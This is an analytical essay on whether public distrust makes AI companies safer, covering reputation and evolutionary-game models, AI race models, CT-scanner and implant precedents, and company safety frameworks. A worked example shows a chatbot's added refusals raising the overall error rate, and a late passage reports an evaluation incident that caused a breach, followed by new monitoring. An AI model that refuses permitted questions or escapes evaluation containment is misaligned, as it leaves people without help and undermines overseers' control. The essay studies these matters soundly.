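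Refusing a technology achieves less when its products can be made abroad and imported. Germany closed reactors and imported electricity, while European farmers fed their animals GM soy from the Americas. Software crosses borders more easily than electricity or soy. Many Italians seem to have got around the 2023 block on ChatGPT, and open-weight models would be even harder to keep out. Data centers can move abroad too, but only to countries that can offer chips and reliable power. The move could increase the hazard if the new host country scrutinized safety less. Refusal is more effective against robotaxis, because a company has to operate in San Francisco to carry passengers there.

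People can easily find a historical case that supports what they already believe. Someone who thinks distrust of AI is dangerous can cite Germany's coal plants, and someone who wants a ban can cite thalidomide. The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because people remember refusals that ended in a disaster or a narrow escape and forget the many products that the public distrusted for a year and then bought anyway.

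To avoid this, before thinking about any precedent, an analyst can write down what would replace the AI product, who could block the product and whether it could return from abroad. She should then look for a case that is similar in those respects but had the opposite outcome to the one she expects. If she compares a medical chatbot to thalidomide, for example, she needs to explain why patients would turn to something safer and how a regulator could keep them from using the same model through a foreign website.

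## Economic models of when distrust makes safety profitable

In the running example, company A's 10% cut in its hazard prevented more incidents than its departing users added or removed by leaving. A company that fears losing customers will make such a cut if the safety work costs less than the value of the business it protects.

### The price of a good reputation

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) and *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) explain how repeat business can keep a seller honest when customers can't judge a product before they buy it. A company that cuts safety saves money until customers find out, and then loses their business. A company will therefore stay safe if the profit it would lose later is worth more than the saving now.

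Suppose a company sells one unit per period at price p. A safe unit costs 10 to make and an unsafe one costs 8. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar of profit next period, so at d = 0.9 that dollar is worth 90 cents. If the company stays safe forever, its profits are worth (p − 10)/(1 − d). If it cuts safety and customers find out after one period, it earns p − 8 once and then nothing. Safety is at least as profitable when:

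(p − 10)/(1 − d) ≥ p − 8

Solving for p gives the lowest price that keeps the company safe:

p = 10 + ((1 − d)/d) × 2

The 10 is the cost of a safe unit, and the 2 is the saving from making an unsafe one. At d = 0.9 the price is 10.22. If the company could charge only 10, it would make no profit from being safe, so it would have nothing to lose by cheating. Customers who understand this should be suspicious of a price that barely covers the cost of a safe product.

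If customers take ten periods to find out that a product is unsafe, the company collects the extra profit ten times before it loses anything. Replacing d with d to the tenth power, about 0.35, raises the price to 13.74 and the markup over the cost of a safe unit from 2% to 37%.

These prices assume that every customer leaves an unsafe company and nobody leaves a safe one. The same kind of calculation shows that changing those assumptions can matter even more than a delay.

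| What customers do (d = 0.9) | Lowest price that keeps the company safe |
|---|---|
| All leave an unsafe company after one period | 10.22 |
| All leave after ten periods | 13.74 |
| Half leave after one period | 12.44 |
| A tenth leave after one period | 30.22 |
| Each period there is a 10% chance that all leave | 12.22 |
| The same, but a safe company also has a 5% chance of losing everyone | 16.44 |

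In the running example, A lost a tenth of its uses. If that were the only penalty for being unsafe, A would have to charge three times its costs for safety to pay for itself. Companies rarely have margins that high, so when a small boycott does make a company safer, the company probably also fears something else, such as more users leaving, a lawsuit or a new law.

The last row of the table covers blanket distrust. A safe company can lose customers because of a false alarm or a rival's scandal, and each loss makes staying safe less profitable. If customers were as likely to abandon a safe company as an unsafe one, no price would be high enough to make safety the more profitable choice. Distrust encourages safety only to the extent that customers are more likely to leave an unsafe company than a safe one, so a more suspicious public does not necessarily produce safer products.

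Slow detection can also send buyers to a less careful company by raising the price of the safe product, even when they know which company is which. Suppose a rival openly sells the unsafe version for 8. If detection takes ten periods, the safe product is priced 5.74 higher, although the safety itself costs only 2 to provide. A buyer who values the extra safety at 4 will choose the unsafe product.

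A minimum safety standard narrows that gap. If a regulator banned the worst shortcuts, so that the least safe legal product cost 9 to make instead of 8, the ten-period price would fall from 13.74 to 11.87. The careful company would benefit because it would have less to gain from cheating, which would make its promises easier to believe.

In Klein and Leffler's account, companies spend the extra profit on things that would lose their value along with the company's reputation, such as advertising, instead of losing it to new competitors. Customers can then infer from heavy advertising that a company has a lot to lose. By this reasoning, an AI company's brand gives it a stronger reason to behave well than its data centers do, since it could rent out the computers after its users had left.

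A company that offers a free chatbot still expects to earn something from each user, perhaps through advertising or a later subscription. That expected profit plays the same role as the markup. Companies that expect to earn very little from their free users have little reason to fear losing them.

Reputation works imperfectly even in favorable conditions. Shapiro's earlier paper, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), shows that a seller who sets quality once and for all will set it lower than if buyers were fully informed, because reputation rewards quality only after a lag. In *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), Rogerson considers buyers who can't judge a product well even after using it. In his model, better companies still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and more arrive on a friend's recommendation. This result requires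 satisfaction to rise with quality, at least on average. The users who preferred a flattering chatbot are a reason to doubt that it does for some AI products.

### Users who pay to check

In Klein and Leffler's argument, customers eventually learn a product's quality without effort or expense. In Bashir and colleagues' model, users instead choose how often to check, and each check lowers their payoff. The model is an evolutionary game, in which people tend to copy strategies that have earned others higher payoffs.

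Each user deals with one developer for ten rounds. In each round, the user gets a payoff of 4 from using a safe product and −0.8 from using an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 whenever she uses its product. Making the product safe costs the developer 0.5 per round, whether or not she uses it. If she uses an unsafe product, the developer pays a penalty of 0.1, which represents fines and legal liability.

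Users have five strategies. They can always use the product without checking, never use it, or check every round and stop using it if it turns out to be unsafe. The other two strategies start like the third, but trusting checkers check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row, and distrustful checkers do so after three unsafe ones. The table gives average payoffs per round, where m is the cost of one check.

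| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Developer's payoff, safe | Developer's payoff, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check every round | 4 − m | −0.08 − m | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Trusting checker | 4 − 0.475m | −0.08 − m | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distrustful checker | 4 − m | −0.08 − 0.475m | 3.5 | 0.39 |

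Against users who never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 and a safe one earns 3.5. Users who check leave an unsafe developer after the first of the ten rounds, so it earns only a tenth of 3.9 from them. If a share s of users check and the rest never do, safety pays when:

3.5 ≥ 3.9(1 − s) + 0.39s

This holds once s reaches 0.4/3.51, or about 11%. A small minority of careful users can protect everyone else, because the developer can't tell which users are careful and has to treat them all the same.

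That result is encouraging, but it depends on checkers noticing the danger at once. If they took five rounds to notice, 20% of users would have to check. If they took nine, the unsafe developer would earn 3.51 even from checkers, and safety would be unprofitable however many users checked. The experiments on faulty advice suggest that users often check poorly, so the real threshold is probably well above 11%.

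The share of users who have to check also depends on how much the developer earns from each use. If a use were worth 1 to the developer instead of 4, 49% of users would have to check. As with a low markup in Klein and Leffler's argument, the developer would have less to lose when a user leaves.

In this model, distrust makes safety more profitable when it leads users to check, but less profitable when it leads them to refuse AI altogether, because the safe developer has paid for safety and gets no sales from them. If half of all users refuse, about 26% of the rest must check for safety to be profitable. If more than about 86% refuse, safety is unprofitable even if all the others check.

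### Why checking tends to disappear

Safety would be profitable at a given moment if 11% of users checked, but that share may not last. When developers are safe, users who check get 4 minus the cost of checking, while those who don't get the full 4. Users copy whoever does better, so checking declines until unsafe products become profitable again.

How far it declines depends on the cost of checking. Checking every round is better for a user than never checking only if it prevents enough harm to cover that cost. This requires about 14% of developers to be unsafe at a cost of 0.1 per check, and 69% at a cost of 0.5. At a cost of 1, checking every round is worse than never checking even if every developer is unsafe, though in that case the user would do better to stop using AI.

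Bashir and colleagues' simulations start with equal numbers of users following each strategy. When the cost of checking is low, all developers soon become safe. At a cost of 0.5, an eighth of what a safe product is worth to its user, the market cycles. Users check less when products are safe, developers respond by becoming unsafe, and users then check more again. At a cost of 1, most users at first stop checking, developers become unsafe, and people then stop using AI altogether.

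In another version, 100 users and 100 developers learn from their own experience instead of copying others. Safety survived at a checking cost of 1 because enough users still checked occasionally, but it weakened at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. When users tried random strategies more often, 56% of developers were still safe at 2. When users learned faster, safety collapsed at 1.5. The exact breaking point therefore doesn't carry over to real markets, but across the versions, higher checking costs make safety less likely to last.

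If the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the 0.5 that safety costs, developers earn more by being safe even when nobody checks. If the penalty is 0.1, a market where all users trust developers and all developers are safe cannot last, because any developer could gain by cutting safety.

The model's main limit is that it has no laxer rival for users to join. Users who leave get a payoff of zero, which means they do without AI and come to no harm. This hardly affects the developer's incentives, because the developer loses the same revenue wherever they go, but it matters a great deal for total harm. A user who stays with an unsafe product for ten rounds loses 8, and one who leaves after the first loses 0.8. If she instead moves to a product twice as harmful and stops checking, she loses 15.2 over the ten rounds. Bashir and colleagues list competing developers among the things that future models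 should include. Without them, the model can help explain how companies respond to distrust, but not whether distrust moves users to less careful companies.

The model also assumes that an unsafe product is bad for its user. When the product benefits its user but harms someone else, as with nonconsensual sexual images, Bashir and colleagues find that unsafe products remain widely used unless the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

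### Users who watch the regulator

Users might find it easier to judge a regulator than a chatbot. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators who can either enforce safety rules or cut corners to save money. In the model, a developer caught by a regulator that enforces the rules loses three times what it would cost to make its product safe, so it complies when it expects enforcement.

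The difficulty is getting regulators to enforce the rules. In the basic version of the model, a regulator receives a payoff of 4 whenever someone uses AI, whether or not it enforces the rules. Enforcement lowers its payoff by 0.5, so the regulator always does better by not enforcing. Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps only temporarily. Once developers become safe, there is nobody to catch, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe developers return.

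Alalawi and colleagues then let users refuse AI whenever the regulator has a bad reputation. A regulator that neglects its job now gets nothing, while one that enforces keeps 3.5 after paying for enforcement. When enforcement costs this little, the market can settle into a state where regulators enforce, developers comply and users trust them. It can't if enforcement costs 5, which is more than the regulator receives. Evaluating the most advanced AI requires expensive computers and sought-after experts, so the high-cost case is a realistic worry.

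The result depends on regulators losing money when people avoid AI. An agency with a fixed budget wouldn't lose money, so users' distrust would have to influence it through politicians instead. As in Bashir's model, users in this model also can't choose between AI systems, and companies can't move to a country with weaker rules.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the user, developer and regulator in the same game. They conclude that making trust conditional on the regulator's reputation may damage cooperation rather than support it. Agents running on GPT-4o were generally more optimistic than those running on Mistral Large. These results are poor evidence of how people would behave, but they suggest that the benefit of conditional trust depends on how the players reason.

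### Businesses that build on someone else's model

Many people use AI through a company that has bought access to a model from a separate provider. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market with one model provider and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. An agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice may lose its reputation or pay a fine, but the provider suffers neither directly.

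The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. More training data reduces accidents, but each additional example helps less than the one before.

Competition leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals, and much of its gain is their loss. With five businesses selling moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), avoiding an accident cost is worth about 2.3 times as much to one business as to the whole industry. If accidents fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, each business aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximize industry profits.

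Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. When more businesses share a market, each sells less and so gains less from reducing its accident rate. In Tsoy's model, more competitors can therefore reduce total spending on safety, even though each business still spends more than the industry as a whole would like.

The provider may spend too little on safety because its work helps every business that uses the model, but it has to bargain with each of them for a share of the benefit. In one plausible case, general safety data becomes less useful for particular tasks as it accumulates. If the provider then charges a flat subscription and captures half of the gain, it collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

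When the provider underspends on safety, the businesses make up the shortfall as long as they do some safety work of their own. The final product is just as safe, but the industry has spent more than it needed to. The product is less safe only when the provider could have done all the safety work more cheaply and the businesses don't fully replace the work it left out.

In this model, the more strongly distrustful customers react to an accident, the more it costs the business, and the more safety the business buys. If accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, doubling the cost of an accident leads a business to use 41% more data and have 29% fewer accidents. The response is less than proportional because each further reduction in accidents takes more data than the last.

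Tsoy also finds that businesses can negotiate a lower fee when they can turn to another provider or to an open-weight model, and that this doesn't change how much the provider spends on safety. But in Klein and Leffler's argument, a fall in the markup can remove the incentive to be safe. The results differ because Tsoy's businesses can see how much safety work the provider has done before they agree on a fee, so the provider doesn't need a large future profit to make its promise believable. A hospital that runs its own tests on a model may be like Tsoy's businesses, while a person choosing a free chatbot is closer to Klein and Leffler's customers.

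If businesses build on an open-weight model, no upstream developer does extra safety training for all of them, so the finished products are generally less safe. In the economic model, whether businesses have access to open weights matters less than whether they switch to them.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller accidents that become rarer with more training data. His main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers, although an appendix adds it. The businesses in his model respond to costs that reach them, so the finding that competing businesses invest heavily in safety does not show that they invest enough to protect people who can't complain, sue or switch to a competitor.

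### Companies in a race

All these models give a safe company time to benefit from its reputation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race in which only the first company to build a very powerful AI matters. Each company has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The company with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

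A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ times the reduction, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when:

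s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table gives results for μ = 1, along with the case in which every team knows how capable the others are.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| High enmity (1), capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| High enmity (1), capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
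| Moderate enmity (0.5), capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Moderate enmity (0.5), capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

This model has no users, so it doesn't include their distrust. A disaster would happen as soon as a team won, before any customer could leave. Distrust could still matter if it reduced how much a team gains by being first. If customers, investors or governments would refuse to give the winner the whole market, the other teams would lose less, which would be like moving from high to moderate enmity. But fear of a general public backlash might not help, because each team would still choose the same level of safety if the backlash reduced the value of success equally for the winner and the losers.

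In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. The reputation models instead consider what customers know about a product's safety, and this information makes companies safer. A company that publishes its safety failures helps customers choose, but one that publishes a record score on a capability test may only show its rivals how far behind they are.

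*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a less extreme race. In the experiment, 338 people recruited online played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved her one and a half. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner received a large prize. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything she had earned. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

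The researchers had planned to test whether people were more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. This may be partly because winning required only slightly more risk than the rival took. One unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to beat someone who was always safe, and even in the highest-risk group that choice carried only a 10% chance of losing everything.

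The state of the race did predict unsafe choices. When the players were level and a player had just chosen safely, her odds of choosing the unsafe option next were almost twice as high if her rival had just chosen it. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and the effects of earlier moves on later ones are hard to separate, so the findings need a new test. The players were also members of the public playing for small sums, and a player's unsafe choices could hurt only that player.

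If companies behave the same way, distrust could reduce safety, because a company that loses customers after a scandal might cut safety to catch up. Klein and Leffler's argument implies a similar risk, because a company that doubts it will survive puts less weight on future profits. If that weight, d, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the price needed to keep the company acting safely rises from 10.22 to 12, just as its customers are becoming less willing to pay. A company that has lost some trust but expects to recover has an incentive to stay safe, since it still has future business to protect.

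### Which model fits a case

The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about who discovers the danger, what else people can use and who gets hurt.

| Model | Who discovers the danger | What people can do instead | Harm to people who aren't users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Leffler, Shapiro | Customers, after a delay | Stop buying from the company; where they go doesn't affect its incentives | Matters only if customers react to it |
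| Bashir and colleagues | Users who pay to check | Do without AI, at no harm | Matters only if it raises the penalty |
| Alalawi and colleagues | Regulators, whose reputation users know | Do without AI, at no harm | Matters only if regulators punish it |
| Tsoy | Businesses, which know how safe the model is | Businesses can do without AI; an appendix adds other providers | Matters only if businesses pay for it; catastrophes left out |
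| Armstrong and colleagues | Nobody, until the winner's AI works or fails | There are no users | A disaster hurts every team; the model doesn't count anyone else |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Players, who see each other's choices and risks | There are no users | None |

None of these models includes both users switching to a less careful company and the harm that company does to other people. Anyone who cites one of them as proof that distrust slows unsafe AI, or merely shifts it to less careful companies, is adding an assumption that isn't in the model.

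An analyst can still use these models by matching their assumptions to the case. A chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines can lose the users it hurts, so an analyst would first estimate how long those users take to notice and how much the company earns from each. Tsoy's model is a better guide for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, if the hospital can test the tool and has to pay for the tool's mistakes. If an image generator harms people who don't use it, what matters is the size of the penalty rather than the share of users who check. The race models fit most closely for a dangerous system that a company never releases.

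## Have companies answered distrust with safer products?

CT scanners, which combine X-rays into detailed images of the inside of the body, are the clearest case of public fear leading to safer products. On October 8, 2009, the FDA warned American hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had changed a scanner's settings a year earlier. More overdoses came to light at other hospitals, and The New York Times ran over 20 articles on medical radiation in two years. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients thought a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 25% in a 2010 survey.

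### Safer scanners

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used patent applications from 2005 to 2015 to see how manufacturers responded. They compared eight patent categories for limiting radiation with 132 categories for other features of the same kinds of machine. Their estimate of the scare's effect is:

(change in safety patents) − (change in other patents)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all radiation devices equally, such as a recession. From 2010 on, each safety category had 1.78 more patents a year than expected from the comparison. Without the scare, each category would have had about 1.63 a year, so patenting of safety features rose by about 110%.

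That figure may be too high, because companies could have moved engineers from other features to safety, which would reduce the number of patents in the comparison group. When Galasso and Luo used more distant comparisons, such as ultrasound machines or artificial joints, the increase was between 56% and 87%. The increase was 36% when they compared safety patents with implant patents and dropped every company that held both kinds, but this excluded more than half of the safety patents.

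Some of the new features were simple, such as a display of the dose and an alarm when it was too high. Another, iterative reconstruction, was a different way of turning X-ray data into an image that could cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but shelved it because it took 45 minutes to produce one slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even with modern computers it was slower at first, and radiologists needed about three months to get used to the pictures.

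GE had made the scanners at Cedars-Sinai, and some of the other overdoses involved Toshiba machines. But Siemens and Philips, which were not involved in the accidents, also developed safer technology. GE and Siemens adopted iterative reconstruction in 2010, Toshiba and Philips in 2011, and Hitachi, a smaller company, in 2015. According to the published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, large and small companies increased their safety patenting similarly, but the large ones introduced more new products.

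Demand changed in two ways. Among older Americans on Medicare, the number of high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to other kinds of imaging. Meanwhile, hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. People were using the risky technology less, and hospitals were paying for safer versions of it. The head of radiology at a Minnesota imaging center called its lower doses "a real selling point". (Fewer scans did not necessarily make patients healthier, since some may have missed a diagnosis.)

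Regulators also pressured manufacturers. The FDA recommended alarms and dose displays, and the industry association wrote them into its standards. But neither asked for iterative reconstruction, so Galasso and Luo attribute it mainly to hospital demand. Their study shows that companies developed and sold safer technology. They did not measure how much radiation patients received or how many got cancer, so we can't tell from the study how much harm the technology prevented.

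Scanner makers had several advantages over AI companies. A machine can display its radiation dose, the buyers employed experts who understood it, and a much safer technique already existed. In Galasso and Luo's model, fear increases innovation overall when existing products are much less safe than science allows, but can reduce it when little improvement is possible. A chatbot company that wants to stop giving bad advice about medicines has plenty of room to improve, but nobody has a comparable ready-made technique for keeping control of a highly capable AI.

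### Implant makers who lost their suppliers

Fear had the opposite effect on medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons then found the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the implants and had far more money. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the plastic, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from it in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it over $40 million.

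DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did other big suppliers, some of which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Galasso and Luo found in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) that implant patenting then fell 36% relative to other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, so the drop was in products such as heart valves and artificial hips. Innovation suffered among implant makers, who could no longer easily get materials, but the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not fall noticeably.

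Galasso and Luo's model shows why a supplier would leave. Suppose buyers' maximum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the material costs nothing to make, and each unit sold brings an expected legal cost of l. The most profitable price is (1 + l)/2, at which the supplier sells to a share (1 − l)/2 of buyers. It sells to half of them without legal risk, to a quarter at l = 0.5, and to none at l = 1, because no buyer will pay more than the expected legal cost.

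The scanner scare and the implant lawsuits affected companies differently. Frightened hospitals would pay more for a safer scanner, and GE and Siemens could sell them one. Scanner makers also had a large business at stake, which gave them a reason to stay and fix the problem. The lawsuits raised DuPont's costs without giving it anything better to sell, and it had almost no implant revenue to protect.

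An AI company that supplies its model to a small mental health app may be closer to DuPont's position. If it earns a few hundred dollars a month from the app and fears a lawsuit, it can cut the app off instead of making the model safer. The app may then shut down or switch to an open-weight model with fewer safeguards.

Lawsuits against the makers themselves seem to delay new products without stopping them for good. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading medical device companies. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the type in dispute. Applications recovered soon afterwards, and devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. One reason for the delay is that plaintiffs may use a redesign as evidence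 that the original was defective. An AI company facing a lawsuit might therefore delay releasing a visible safety change, even while working on it.

### What AI companies may do if a rival is careless

Many AI companies publish frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, such as an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these promises are voluntary, and several depend on what competitors do.

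| Framework | What happens if a rival has weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area if it confirms the facts, announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if its close rivals all have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them. If a close rival is careless, it makes no such promise. |
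| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind's use of the framework's safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
| Meta, February 2025 | There is no separate clause, but the strictest category covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A rival's release could mean that Meta's model no longer qualifies. |

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, still used the framework's existing thresholds to classify Astra, the company's most capable model at the time.

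Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. The next sentence of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the conditions, so quoting the statement alone makes the clause look looser than it is. But the condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival is still weak, because OpenAI could meet it while giving up most of its own safeguards if the rival had almost none. Only the condition about overall risk protects against that, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it.

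If two companies both kept OpenAI's promise, neither could cause the other to make its safeguards weaker than those of the least careful company in the market. For example, if the least careful company's safeguards rated 20 out of 100 and the two companies' rated 80, theirs could fall toward 20 but not below it. A minimum legal standard would therefore limit how far every company's safeguards could fall.

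Anthropic's policy describes when competitors' behavior would make the company more careful. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a pledge to pause that applied whatever rivals did, but the company has since dropped it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a close rival is careless, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. The old pledge was less firm than it looked, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from an Anthropic insider, points out that earlier versions already warned that the company might revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

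OpenAI has also made a promise to yield to a careful competitor. Felstead quotes its charter, in which OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. (OpenAI defines this as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.)

These clauses are direct evidence that companies expect competition to penalize caution. Anthropic expects responsible developers to fall behind if they pause alone, and OpenAI mentions the danger of a race to the bottom. But the clauses are not evidence that customers are the cause, since a company that falls behind can also lose investors, researchers and government contracts. One reason OpenAI gives is that its own safeguards prevent less harm once someone else has released an equally dangerous system without them, which would hold even if OpenAI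 lost no sales.

### Do safer AI companies gain customers?

If customers reward safety, companies with better safety records should grow faster, other things being equal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. The table shows the index's December 2025 grades alongside the market figures from Zou's survey and Apptopia's estimates.

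| Company | Safety grade | Main assistant for, June 2026 | Share of US daily app users, January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 7.0% | 1.5% to 13.1% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 58.2% | 45.3% to 38.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 25.4% | about 25% throughout |
| xAI | D | 1.8% | – |
| DeepSeek | D | 0.6% | – |

The companies with the worst grades have the fewest users. If a C+ counts as 2.3, a C as 2 and a D as 1, the correlation between grade and share in Zou's survey is 0.67. But with only five companies, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. If the true correlation were 0.67, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 15 comparable companies, and the market doesn't have that many. Growth shows no pattern by grade, since Anthropic and OpenAI had the same grade and moved in opposite directions.

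The main problem is that the companies differ in so many other ways, and a larger sample would not solve it. Claude grew after Anthropic released better models. Google can put Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine, so millions of people come across it without choosing it. Companies with more revenue may also do better on safety because they can hire more safety researchers and publish more of the documents that graders look for.

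The grades are also a poor measure of what users experience. They cover things like planning for catastrophic risks, whistleblower protection and how much a company discloses. A company could get a good grade while its chatbot gave worse medical advice than a competitor's. Most customers have probably never seen the index, so they can't be responding to it directly.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and two days later it refused the Pentagon's terms. Claude's share of American app users then rose sharply, but it is hard to tell what customers were rewarding. Looking only at the refusal would suggest that they reward caution. Their numbers also grew despite the dropped promise, which could mean that they don't care about caution, but more likely few of them had heard of the promise.

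A better test would hold the model constant. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model from their own servers. If some add a safety filter and others don't, researchers could compare how fast each gains customers, after allowing for price and speed. Differences in model quality could not explain the results. However, the results would mostly reflect the choices of software developers.

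### Telling a real response from a cosmetic one

A company under pressure can make its product safer or just announce that it has. The best evidence of a real response is testing that shows the product has become less hazardous. Outsiders can ask the chatbot similar questions before and after the change, using new ones each time so that the company can't prepare for them. They should also test similar products that did not change, for comparison. A fall in reported incidents is weaker evidence, because scandals tend to follow unusually bad months, so reports will often fall afterwards even if the company does nothing.

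It is also important to count the questions that the chatbot no longer answers. Suppose it gives seriously wrong answers to 1% of questions about medicines. After a scandal, the company adds a safeguard. The chatbot now declines a fifth of these questions, and its error rate on the rest falls to 0.5%. The company can truthfully announce that it has halved the error rate. But if people guess when the chatbot declines, and 5% of their guesses are seriously wrong, the error rate across all the questions is:

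0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The safeguard has made things worse. If the same people instead ask a pharmacist who is wrong 0.1% of the time, the total error rate falls to 0.42%, an even larger improvement than the company announced.

When nobody has measured the hazard, a commitment is more convincing if the company has to give something up to keep it, because a company that only wants to look careful has less reason to make it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced new safeguards after a security incident during a model evaluation led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reports that OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced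 training.

Both steps are hard on a company that is short of computing power and racing its competitors. OpenAI's willingness to take them suggests that it took the problem seriously, but doesn't show how much the monitoring catches. The steps are also weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes them to the breach and to signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI would have had reason to act on both even if no user had heard of them.

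Outside verification matters because all four companies in the framework comparison decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for independent testing when the company thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. Anthropic selects outside reviewers for its risk reports, subject to approval by a trust that helps oversee the company. It will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days and leaves them free to criticize it. Anthropic also pays for a roughly annual check of whether it followed its own policy, but that check doesn't assess whether its models are safe. Anthropic grades its own progress toward the goals in its safety roadmap, so those grades deserve no more weight than other companies' self-praise.

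Some changes are almost impossible to verify from outside. The public can read some of the terms of OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract but can't check how the military uses the models, because the contract covers classified work. An outsider could test Character.AI's age limits much more easily, by trying to open an account as a teenager.

A real response should also last after the news has faded. Patenting of safer scanner technology kept growing for years after the overdoses, but the increase was not statistically clear until 2013. Simple features such as alarms reached the market much sooner. An analyst who checks a month after an AI scandal will see mostly quick fixes and may miss slower research that matters more.

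Anthropic's promise to pause lasted from September 2023 to February 2026, and the company never had to carry it out before giving it up. Since then it has tightened some of its rules and loosened others. In April 2026 it gave its oversight trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see complete risk reports, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

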